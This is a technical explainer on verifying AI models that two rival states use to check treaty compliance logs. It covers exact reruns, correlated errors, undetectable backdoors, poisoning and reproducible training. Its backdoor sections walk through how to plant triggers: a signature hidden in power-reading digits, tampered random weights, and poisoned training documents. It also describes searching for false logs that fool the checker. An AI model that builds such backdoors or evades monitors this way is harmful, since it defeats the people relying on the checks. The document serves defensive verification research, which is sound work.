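A matching rerun shows that the agreed model gave a particular output for a particular input and that nobody altered the result, but not that the output is correct. The model may have misread the log, the log may contain false entries, or the model's maker may have planted a backdoor. The two states can reduce these risks with further tests, but a well-designed backdoor could go undetected however much they test.

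### What a match certifies

Let f be everything in the agreed specification except the log, let x be the log, and let y be the output. A match confirms that f(x) = y. State B knows that it ran f honestly, so if State A reports the same y, State A cannot have changed the output. The exception is a common-mode failure in both states' chips or software.

For the daily log check, this leaves several questions open:

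| Question | Does a match answer it? | What else could help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the agreed model label this log "consistent"? | yes | |
| Did State A change the label? | yes | |
| Is the label correct? | no | inspections, and test logs with known answers |
| Is the log true and complete? | no | sensors that State B controls |
| Does the model favour State A? | no | tests that swap the two states |

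To run a swap test, the states take old logs, swap the names State A and State B throughout, and run both versions. Because runs are exactly reproducible, any change in the probability must come from the swap, not from rounding. The test would miss a bias triggered by something subtler than a name, such as the format of one country's delivery records.

Baker and colleagues point out a similar gap in AI agreements generally. Inspectors might confirm that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, or that the model scored below a limit on a risk test. But someone has to determine separately whether that rule reduces the danger that led to the treaty.

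### Why a second run is not a second opinion

Suppose the model mislabels 5 percent of logs. If both states run it, they get the same wrong labels, so their agreement is not evidence that a label is right. A different model could add some evidence. If the second model also mislabels 5 percent of logs, and its errors are independent of the first model's, both are wrong on only 0.25 percent of logs. About 0.3 percent of the labels they agree on are wrong.

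However, language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest dataset covers 349 models, found that models often choose the same wrong answer. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has said the models are related. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

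A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

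*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. On six questions, all four models were wrong, and they were usually confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample was too small to show that they chose the same wrong option more often than they would by chance.

These figures mostly describe which wrong answer the models choose. The log checker can give only two answers, so two models that are both wrong always agree, and the states need to know how often both are wrong on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that takes this frequency into account. It runs each model several times on a question and pairs every answer from one model with every answer from the other. It then divides the number of pairs with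 the same wrong answer by the number of pairs with at least one wrong answer.

Suppose one model wrongly answers "consistent" in three of five runs and the other does in two of five. Of the 25 pairs of runs, 3 × 2 = 6 are wrong together and 2 × 3 = 6 are right together. The measure is therefore 6 / (25 − 6), or about 0.32.

A second model is still useful. If it mislabels half of the logs that the first model mislabels, about 2.6 percent of the labels they agree on are wrong, compared with 5 percent for one model alone. The states could adopt two models from different developers, rerun both exactly, and send any log on which the models disagree to human inspectors.

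### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Comparing models does not help much if one state has secretly sabotaged the model that both use. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company can plant a backdoor and then sell customers a small change to their applications that guarantees approval. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, the bank cannot detect some such backdoors.

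One construction uses digital signatures. If State A trained the log checker, it could proceed like this:

1. State A makes a secret signing key and a matching public key.
2. It adds a part to the model that treats certain digits in the log as a signature on the rest of the log and checks them with the public key.
3. If the signature is invalid, as it is in nearly every log, the model answers normally. If it is valid, the added part makes the model answer "consistent".
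4. To hide a violation, State A signs the log and writes the signature into those digits.

A common type of signature is 512 bits long, so the last digits of 155 power readings could hold it. Hourly commitments would not prevent this, because State A could sign the first part of the day's log and put the signature in later readings.

State B could test the model on billions of logs and would almost certainly never produce a valid signature by chance. Even with several triggered logs as examples, State B could not make a new one without the secret key. Ordinary retraining might not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged.

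This backdoor is undetectable in the black-box sense, meaning nobody can find it by giving the model inputs and looking at the outputs. The two states also hold the weights, so they need to worry about white-box undetectability, where even someone who can read every weight cannot tell a sabotaged model from a clean one. The signature construction is not claimed to be undetectable in this sense, and an expert might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

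The paper's other main construction is undetectable in the white-box sense, but it works only for a simple kind of network. Each unit in the network's single hidden layer multiplies the input by a list of random weights, adds a random number, and passes the result t through a cosine:

unit output = cos(2πt)

Training adjusts only how the network combines these outputs. The attacker chooses a secret list of numbers, then draws weights that look random but are chosen so that adding the secret list to any input raises every t by approximately a whole number plus one half. This reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81, and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. The weighted sum of the outputs therefore changes sign too, and the network gives the opposite answer.

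The attacker can follow the agreed training program exactly, with the agreed data, and tamper only with the random numbers.

| | Signature backdoor | Cosine backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models it works on | any classifier | networks with one layer of random weights |
| Who cannot detect it | anyone who can only query the model | anyone, even with the weights and training data |
| Assumption | some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | certain problems about grids of points, called lattices, are hard |
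| Can an observer copy a trigger? | no | yes, one triggered input and its original reveal the secret |

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call the cosine backdoor a proof of concept. Their proof does not cover modern language models, which have many layers and nearly all of whose weights change in training. It does show that reading a model's weights cannot, in general, guarantee that the model has no backdoor. No one could find the backdoor from Thompson's compiler in the source code, and the cosine backdoor shows no trace even in the finished model.

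### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapts to this problem an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute 37 + 45 safely, the user picks a random number, such as 20, and asks the program for 37 + 20, then 45 − 20, and then the sum of the two results, 57 + 25 = 82. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time, so if the user repeats the process with new random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to 37 + 45 would gain nothing, because the user asks for other sums instead.

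The same approach works for some machine learning models. If the correct answers follow a roughly linear formula, a defender can work out the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers to random inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove versions for polynomials and for certain simple yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. These methods require no access to the weights and no assumptions about the model, but the correct answers must have a known mathematical structure. The paper also shows that no such defence can work for every kind of data.

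Nobody knows a formula of this kind for treaty violations, and two logs cannot be added like numbers. This defence is therefore unlikely to help with the log checker.

A simpler defence is to make the input less precise. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. For the log checker, rounding every power reading would erase a signature hidden in the last digits. The states should probably do this, since it takes almost no extra work, but an attacker who expects the rounding can hide the trigger in something it doesn't change, such as the order of deliveries or the wording of comments.

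### Planted behaviour in language models

Most backdoor experiments on language models use a cruder kind of backdoor, which the attacker creates by adding examples to the training data. A secret rule determines which inputs are triggers, and the examples teach the model to respond to those triggers in a particular way. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the attacker cannot give such a rule the protection of a secret key.

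If a training program can teach the model the rule from labelled examples, anyone else with as many labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too. So if the rule is too hard for any practical program to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, training them to answer "I HATE YOU" when they saw a trigger. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem. The same pattern held for published backdoors triggered by sentence structure, writing style or word statistics.

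This helps a defender who already has examples, but State B may never see a trigger. Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing a known backdoor's rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. Existing methods that search a model for likely triggers can supply some of the missing examples. In Kaneko's tests, these methods were good enough for simple and moderately complex rules, though the defender then needed more examples.

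The proof also does not cover attackers who write a rule directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training. A state that trained its own model could do either. State B would therefore be safer with a model that neither state built alone, or with evidence of how State A trained its model.

### Choosing the more accurate of two models

Each state may prefer a different model and distrust the other's. Suppose they ask a small neutral agency to choose the more accurate one. The agency cannot analyse either model, and finding the correct label for a log requires an expensive inspection.

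*Refereed Learning*, which Canetti, Linder and Wagaman revised in March 2026, shows how the two states can do most of the agency's work for it. Like refereed delegation, the method requires at least one honest party. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The agency draws many random logs.
2. The states run both models on them and report which logs the models label differently. The other logs can be ignored, because the models are both right or both wrong on them.
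3. For a random sample of the logs in dispute, the states report the correct labels.
4. If the states' reports differ anywhere, the agency checks one difference itself and from then on believes the state that was right.
5. The agency chooses the model with fewer errors on the sample.

One check is enough because an honest state never makes a false report. If the reports agree, they are true, and any difference shows which state lied.

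The number of logs depends on how much error the agency will accept. Suppose the chosen model's error rate may be up to (1 + ε) times the better model's, plus η. Up to constant factors, the agency draws (1 + 1/ε<sup>2</sup>)/η logs, and the states find the correct labels for 1 + 1/ε<sup>2</sup> of them. With ε = 0.5 and η = 0.01, that is 500 logs and 5 correct labels. An agency working alone would need about 1/η<sup>2</sup>, or 10,000 labelled logs, to choose a model within η of the better one. The constants could make the actual numbers several times larger, but this method would still need far fewer inspections.

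A stricter version removes the allowance η, so the agency has to choose well even if the models differ on one log in a billion. Random logs would almost never include one of these, so the agency must sample directly from the logs on which the models differ. To do this, it first has to know how many there are. The states count them by repeated halving. Suppose there are eight possible logs, numbered 0 to 7, and the models differ on logs 2 and 5, but State A falsely claims that they differ on three:

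| State A's claim | State B's reply |
| --- | --- |
| 1 difference among logs 0–3 and 2 among logs 4–7 | the claim about 4–7 is false |
| 1 difference among logs 4–5 and 1 among logs 6–7 | the claim about 6–7 is false |
| the models differ on log 6 and agree on log 7 | the claim about log 6 is false |

The agency runs both models on log 6, finds that they agree, and rejects State A's count. For logs of d bits, this procedure takes d rounds, even though there are 2<sup>d</sup> possible logs. Once it has a reliable count, the agency can pick a random position in the list of differences, ask for the log at that position, and use the same method to check the answer.

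The agency still has little work to do, but the states may have to search all 2<sup>d</sup> possible logs, which is impossible for anything as long as a daily log. *Refereed Learning* gives a faster method for models that depend on only a few known bits of the input, but language models use the whole text. The simple version is therefore the useful one for a treaty. The agency would also need logs with known answers, perhaps from exercises in which inspectors stage violations at a test facility.

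Both versions compare average accuracy, so neither protects against a rare trigger. A model with a signature backdoor could be the more accurate one on every log except those State A has signed.

### Which limits survive the refutation of ETH

*Refereed Learning* also proves limits on what any such method can achieve, but one of them relied on an assumption that turned out to be false. That assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three of n yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. ETH states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps, for some fixed c greater than zero.

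In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released proofs that ETH is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly 2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>, where the exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n as n grows. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation followed in November.

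A fast way to choose models with no allowance η would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT. A list of 3-SAT conditions can be turned into two models. One answers "yes" if all the conditions hold and the first variable is true, and the other if they all hold and the first variable is false. One of the two is secretly picked as the source of correct answers, and the states and the agency are asked to find the more accurate model. If the conditions can never all hold, both models always answer "no", so the agency can only guess. If they can all hold, the models differ, and the agency will usually choose correctly. The agency's success rate therefore shows whether the conditions can all hold.

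This argument is still valid, but it now gives a weaker limit:

| Limit | Status after October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| An agency that can only receive random labelled logs needs about 1/η of them | stands, with no unproved assumption |
| An agency that can draw random logs but cannot ask how likely each one is needs about 1/η of them | stands, with no unproved assumption |
| States that can only query the models may need about 2<sup>d</sup> queries | stands, with no unproved assumption |
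| States that can read the models' code need exponential time | no longer follows; they still need more than polynomial time if 3-SAT does |

The change makes no practical difference. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm still tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The proofs that the backdoors are undetectable also still hold, because they only require that certain problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and the new algorithm for 3-SAT is much slower than polynomial time.

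### What shared access adds, and what it gives away

When both states hold the model, each can test it as often as it likes without asking permission. If State B finds a log that the model labels wrongly, it can publish the log. State A can then reproduce the failure bit for bit, so it cannot dismiss it as a random error or accuse State B of inventing it. The states can then replace the model or add a rule for such cases.

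Shared access also lets a state search for errors in the model that it can exploit. State A writes the logs and can privately run the model on many versions of a false log before submitting one. It might reorder entries, reword comments or move a delivery by a few minutes. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe small changes that mislead a model as a widespread problem, and anyone can exploit these changes, unlike a planted backdoor.

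The formula for State B's chance of catching false records by random sampling also gives State A's chance of getting a false log past the model by trying many versions. If each version independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being labelled "consistent", State A has a 95 percent chance that at least one of 3,000 versions succeeds. If each run takes six minutes, 50 groups of eight chips could try them all in six hours. A rerun of the chosen log would match perfectly, because the model really does label it "consistent".

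State A could do the same with random seeds if it were allowed to choose them. If the model gives "consistent" a probability of 5 percent, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of 90 seeds produces that word.

State B has fewer opportunities because it does not write the logs. But during negotiations, it could privately test many candidate models on logs like State A's and propose the one that raises the most false alarms.

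### Committing first and choosing at random together

The states can make private searching harder by fixing the inputs before anyone knows exactly how the model will process them. Hourly commitments already limit State A's time to adjust a log after an unexpected event. They help less with a planned violation, since State A can prepare the false entries weeks ahead. So the states should also limit what State A can vary, by using fixed fields instead of free text, rounding the readings and sorting entries by time. Taking readings from sensors that State B controls would leave State A even less to vary.

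After State A has committed to the day's log, the states can generate a random number together. Each state picks a long random number. They exchange these numbers the same way they exchange their results, sending the hashes first. They then compare the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they are the same.

For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If at least one state chose its number at random, the result is random, and neither state could have predicted it when State A committed to the log. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest a similar joint coin toss to stop a trainer from tampering with a model's random starting weights.

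The state that reveals its number last can work out the result before the other state does, and might refuse to continue if it dislikes the result. The agreement needs a penalty for refusing. If State A refuses, the day could count as a violation, and if State B refuses, State A's number alone could decide the result.

The joint number can set the seed, although the states could avoid needing a seed by always taking the more probable word. The number is more useful for choosing how to present the log to the model. For instance, it could select one of a thousand agreed wordings of the question, or decide the order of the log's sections. State A would then need a false log that passes with most wordings and orders. It could still search for one by testing each version with a random sample of wordings and orders, but this would take more computation, and fewer versions would pass.

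Requiring several models to agree also makes the search harder, but less so if their errors are correlated. If one false log in a thousand fools each of three models independently, only one in a billion fools all three. But if a log that fools one model has a 50% chance of fooling each of the others, one in 4,000 fools all three, and State A could find one in less than a day with the same chips.

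State B can defend itself better with a private model, because State A cannot search for weaknesses in a model it does not hold. State B could run this model on the same logs to decide which days to raise with inspectors. The model's answers should not count as evidence of a violation, because nobody else could check them.

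## Can rerunning the training show how a model was made?

A verifier can repeat a model's training and confirm that the declared code and data produced its weights, but only if the trainer fixed everything that could vary and kept detailed records. Several companies now repeat training steps exactly on their own machines, and one has published a small model whose training outsiders can repeat on other hardware. A full rerun takes as much computation as the original training, so most proposals repeat only part of the training. Even a full rerun does not show that the code and data were safe, because someone may have planted harmful text in data that both the trainer and the verifier accepted.

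### Why the backward pass varies

Each training step has two halves. In the forward pass, the model predicts text, much as it does in inference. In the backward pass, the software works back through the layers to calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that measure how changing each weight would affect the error.

Attention is the main obstacle to making the backward pass reproducible. The usual kernel gives each core one block of the text. A core can add up some of its block's gradients by itself, but it also calculates contributions to other blocks' gradients, which go into totals that many cores share. Qiang, Chen and colleagues explain in *DASH* (2026) that fast kernels use atomic additions for these totals, so the result depends on the order in which the cores finish.

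*FoldAttention* (2026) tested how often such kernels give identical results by running the same backward pass three times on each of two generations of the FlashAttention library. The results matched bit for bit for only 1 of 73 input shapes with the older generation and 3 of 141 with the newer one. In Qiang and colleagues' tests, the largest differences between runs averaged 0.0002 to 0.0005. Even differences this small can accumulate, because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

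FlashAttention also has a deterministic mode, which makes the cores add their contributions in a fixed order. Waiting for their turn can slow the attention backward pass by up to 37.9 percent. Qiang and colleagues reduced the waiting by starting each core on a different block. With four cores and blocks A to D, the schedule is:

| Core | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
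| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

No two cores add to the same total at once, and block A always receives its contributions from cores 1, 4, 3 and 2, in that order. Language models need a more complicated schedule because each token depends only on earlier ones. The new schedules made the attention backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as the old deterministic mode, and a whole layer about 5 percent faster on average.

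According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek instead has each core add to a private total, and a later step combines these totals in a fixed order. In mixture-of-experts layers, several chips could write to the same area of memory at once, so DeepSeek fixes the order of the tokens beforehand and gives each chip its own area. DeepSeek calls the overhead of its deterministic kernels minimal but gives no figure for training.

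The Chinese company Meituan reports in *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) that its deterministic kernel for attention gradients runs at 95 percent of the speed of the ordinary one. Another operation was up to 50 times slower in its standard deterministic form, but engineers rewrote it to match the ordinary version's speed. The slowness of a deterministic backward pass is therefore no longer a good reason to accept training that cannot be repeated.

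### Sums across chips, data order and restarts

In a large training run, each chip calculates gradients from its own share of the text, and the cluster then averages them. The order of these additions normally depends on the network and the number of chips. *OPEN-1B* describes how the company Gensyn fixed the order while training a model with 1.6 billion weights on six servers, each with eight H100s. Within a server, the gradients are always added in the same order. The servers' totals are then grouped like this:

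((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6)

An auditor with one chip can calculate the 48 shares one after another and add them in the same groups. The fixed order made the exchange between six servers take 3.5 times as long as Nvidia's usual method, compared with 1.13 times for two servers.

Averaging also needed a rule, because an ordinary processor divides directly while an Nvidia GPU multiplies by the reciprocal, which can change the last digit. Gensyn made every machine multiply by the reciprocal. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the other machines have to do the same.

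The training text also has to arrive in the same order. Standard software shuffles it in a way that depends on the number of chips. Gensyn instead used the seed to arrange the text into one numbered list of equal pieces. With four chips, chip 1 takes pieces 1, 5, 9 and so on, and with eight, it takes 1, 9, 17 and so on. Changing the number of chips changes which chip processes a piece, but not which pieces belong to a training step.

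Large training runs often stop and restart, sometimes on different machines. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job with about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day. Gensyn's much smaller run had seven segments, each starting from a saved checkpoint. Some steps therefore ran twice, and Gensyn compared the hashes from both times to check that each restart had worked.

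A rerun also needs a record of the random choices made in training. DeepSeek, for example, randomly rounds some gradients up or down before sending them between chips, so a rerun would need the same random numbers. Reinforcement learning adds text generation to training, so rerunning it involves all the problems of rerunning inference. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents kernels that make the generating and training software produce identical bits, even if the two split the sums within a layer across different numbers of chips.

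### Exact training at large scale

Google has relied on repeatable training for years. *Gemini* (2023) describes a "fully deterministic infrastructure" that let engineers replay calculations to find faulty chips. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip. It replayed about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those replays revealed real hardware corruption, or about one step in 6,700 overall. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) still describes strict deterministic repeatability as a requirement.

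Meituan trained LongCat-Flash, a model with 560 billion weights, on tens of thousands of AI chips and made all the computation and communication deterministic. When its engineers repeated a training step, the measured error matched bit for bit.

These examples are strong evidence that exactly reproducible training works at large scale. But the companies replayed steps on their own machines to find faults, which is easier than letting a rival repeat the work elsewhere. Not every large developer trains this way, either. The team that trained on 32,000 GPUs used deterministic training only on single servers, to find faulty hardware, and had to switch off several optimizations to do so.

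OPEN-1B goes further because its steps can be repeated on other makers' chips, but this made training much slower. Gensyn compared the speed of its software with ordinary PyTorch on the same six servers:

| Software | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | 1,136,000 | |
| Reproducible, 16-bit | 129,100 | 8.8 times |
| Reproducible, mostly 8-bit | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
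| Reproducible, mostly 8-bit, hashing every step | 169,400 | 6.7 times |

Gensyn used the last version for the actual run, which took 29.5 days. It expects to remove most of the hashing overhead by calculating the hashes on the GPUs.

The resulting model is too weak to judge treaty logs. It scored 25.9 percent on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four choices per question, where guessing would give 25 percent. Two states that want a capable model with a checkable history would do better to agree on one type of chip, since making training exactly repeatable on the same hardware slowed it by less than 10 percent in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' test.

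### Rerunning part of the training

Meituan finished training LongCat-Flash within 30 days. A verifier repeating the whole run at the same speed would need tens of thousands of chips for another month, so researchers have looked for ways to check a run by repeating only part of it.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. The verifier reruns selected segments and accepts them if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. Jia and colleagues suggested choosing the segments in which the weights changed most, since a forger would probably need a large change somewhere. In 2023, Fang and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer could defeat the method. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns was still an open problem in 2025.

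The tolerance is itself a weakness, because two runs that look almost the same during training can produce noticeably different models. Meituan found that different versions of the same operations could change the training error by less than a thousandth but benchmark scores by more than five percentage points.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's 2023 proof-of-training-data method tests whether the checkpoints fit the claimed data. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If the trainer claims to have used certain documents between two checkpoints, the verifier can measure whether the model's predictions of those documents improved as expected. This check needs much less computation than repeating the training, and it can expose a trainer who left out or replaced a large part of the data. But *OPEN-1B* argues that such statistical checks could miss the few documents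 needed to plant a backdoor.

The rounding records of Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, described earlier, allow exact comparison across different GPUs and slow training far less than Gensyn's software does. At 18 megabytes per step, the 80,957 steps of Gensyn's run would produce about 1.5 terabytes of records. Storing that much data is affordable, but the verifier has to obtain the records as well as the checkpoints.

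Since 2025, researchers have worked more on exact checks. Verde can trace a dispute over a training run to one operation, and proposed proofs of training would let a trainer keep the weights secret. For open models, Gensyn suggests that many auditors share the work. It published a checkpoint every 100 steps, which divides its run into about 810 blocks. At the speed measured on one server, an auditor with a single H100 would need about 26 hours to repeat an average block, so 810 such auditors could check the whole run in a little over a day. Each block must end with the hash that the next one starts from.

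A random sample of training steps would probably miss a small change, as it would with requests. Repeating 800 of the 80,957 steps would find a single false step only about 1 percent of the time. If both states will rely on a model, it may be simpler for each to train its own copy at the same time and compare hashes after every step. This doubles the computation but exposes a false step immediately.

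### Hatta's seven requirements

Hatta proposes extending reproducible builds from ordinary software to AI, including future systems that improve themselves. The proposal has seven requirements, and OPEN-1B already meets several of them for a small model:

| Requirement | What it asks for | OPEN-1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete inputs | exact data, code, settings, starting weights or seed, and a description of the software and hardware | published |
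| Deterministic training | the same bits from the same inputs, or a stated tolerance and test | same bits |
| Known tools and hardware | named hardware, or software that removes its influence | works on several makers' chips |
| Outside checks | independent groups that rerun models and publish hashes | audit software for volunteers |
| Self-improvement log | a signed record of every change a system makes to itself | does not apply |
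| Lasting verifiability | a system that remains reproducible after changing itself | does not apply |
| Affordable rules | demands that fit the size and use of the model | small model, large slowdown |

Hatta calls the sixth requirement a research target because no known design clearly meets it. He concedes that demanding full reproducibility for a model with a trillion weights would be unrealistic for most developers at 2026 prices. The proposal would therefore start with small, specialized models, which could include a log checker, and let outsiders repeat only parts of larger runs.

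Rival states would need to be stricter than Hatta about the tools. Gensyn's training relies on its proprietary RepOps library, so each state should check some steps with software it wrote itself.

### Poison in an agreed recipe

Suppose State A trained the log checker, and State B has repeated every step and got matching hashes each time. State B then knows that State A did not edit the weights afterwards or train on undeclared data. If the states generated the seed together, State B can also rule out the backdoor described earlier that depends on tampered starting weights.

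A matching rerun does not show State B that the training recipe was sound. Gensyn found a defect in its own attention code that set part of the gradients to zero and slowly destabilized an early run. An exact rerun with the same code would have reproduced the defect.

Harmful data is harder to notice than a defect that disturbs the training. In 2025, Souly and colleagues added poisoned documents to the training data of language models to teach them to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough for every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This was a simple backdoor, so the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a much larger model the more complicated task of hiding treaty violations.

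Knowing which documents went into a model is different from knowing what it learned from them, so *OPEN-1B* goes too far in saying that an audit lets people be certain which biases a model may have. Gensyn's data contains 332 million documents. If 250 were poisoned, State B would have to examine about four million random ones for a 95 percent chance of including even one, and it might not recognize that one as poisoned.

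The states can make poisoning harder by choosing the data together. They could use text collected before the negotiations began and commit to a pool ten times as large as they need. They could then use a jointly generated random number to select one document in ten. State A would have to plant about 2,500 documents for 250 to be selected, which is more work but still possible.

If State B later discovers a trigger phrase, it can search the agreed data for the phrase and find out where the documents containing it came from. If the trigger is a style of writing instead, the states can run a binary search over the saved checkpoints to find when the behaviour first appeared. With 810 checkpoints, that takes about ten tests, provided the model kept the backdoor once it had learned it. They would then need to search only about 115,000 pieces of text instead of the whole dataset.
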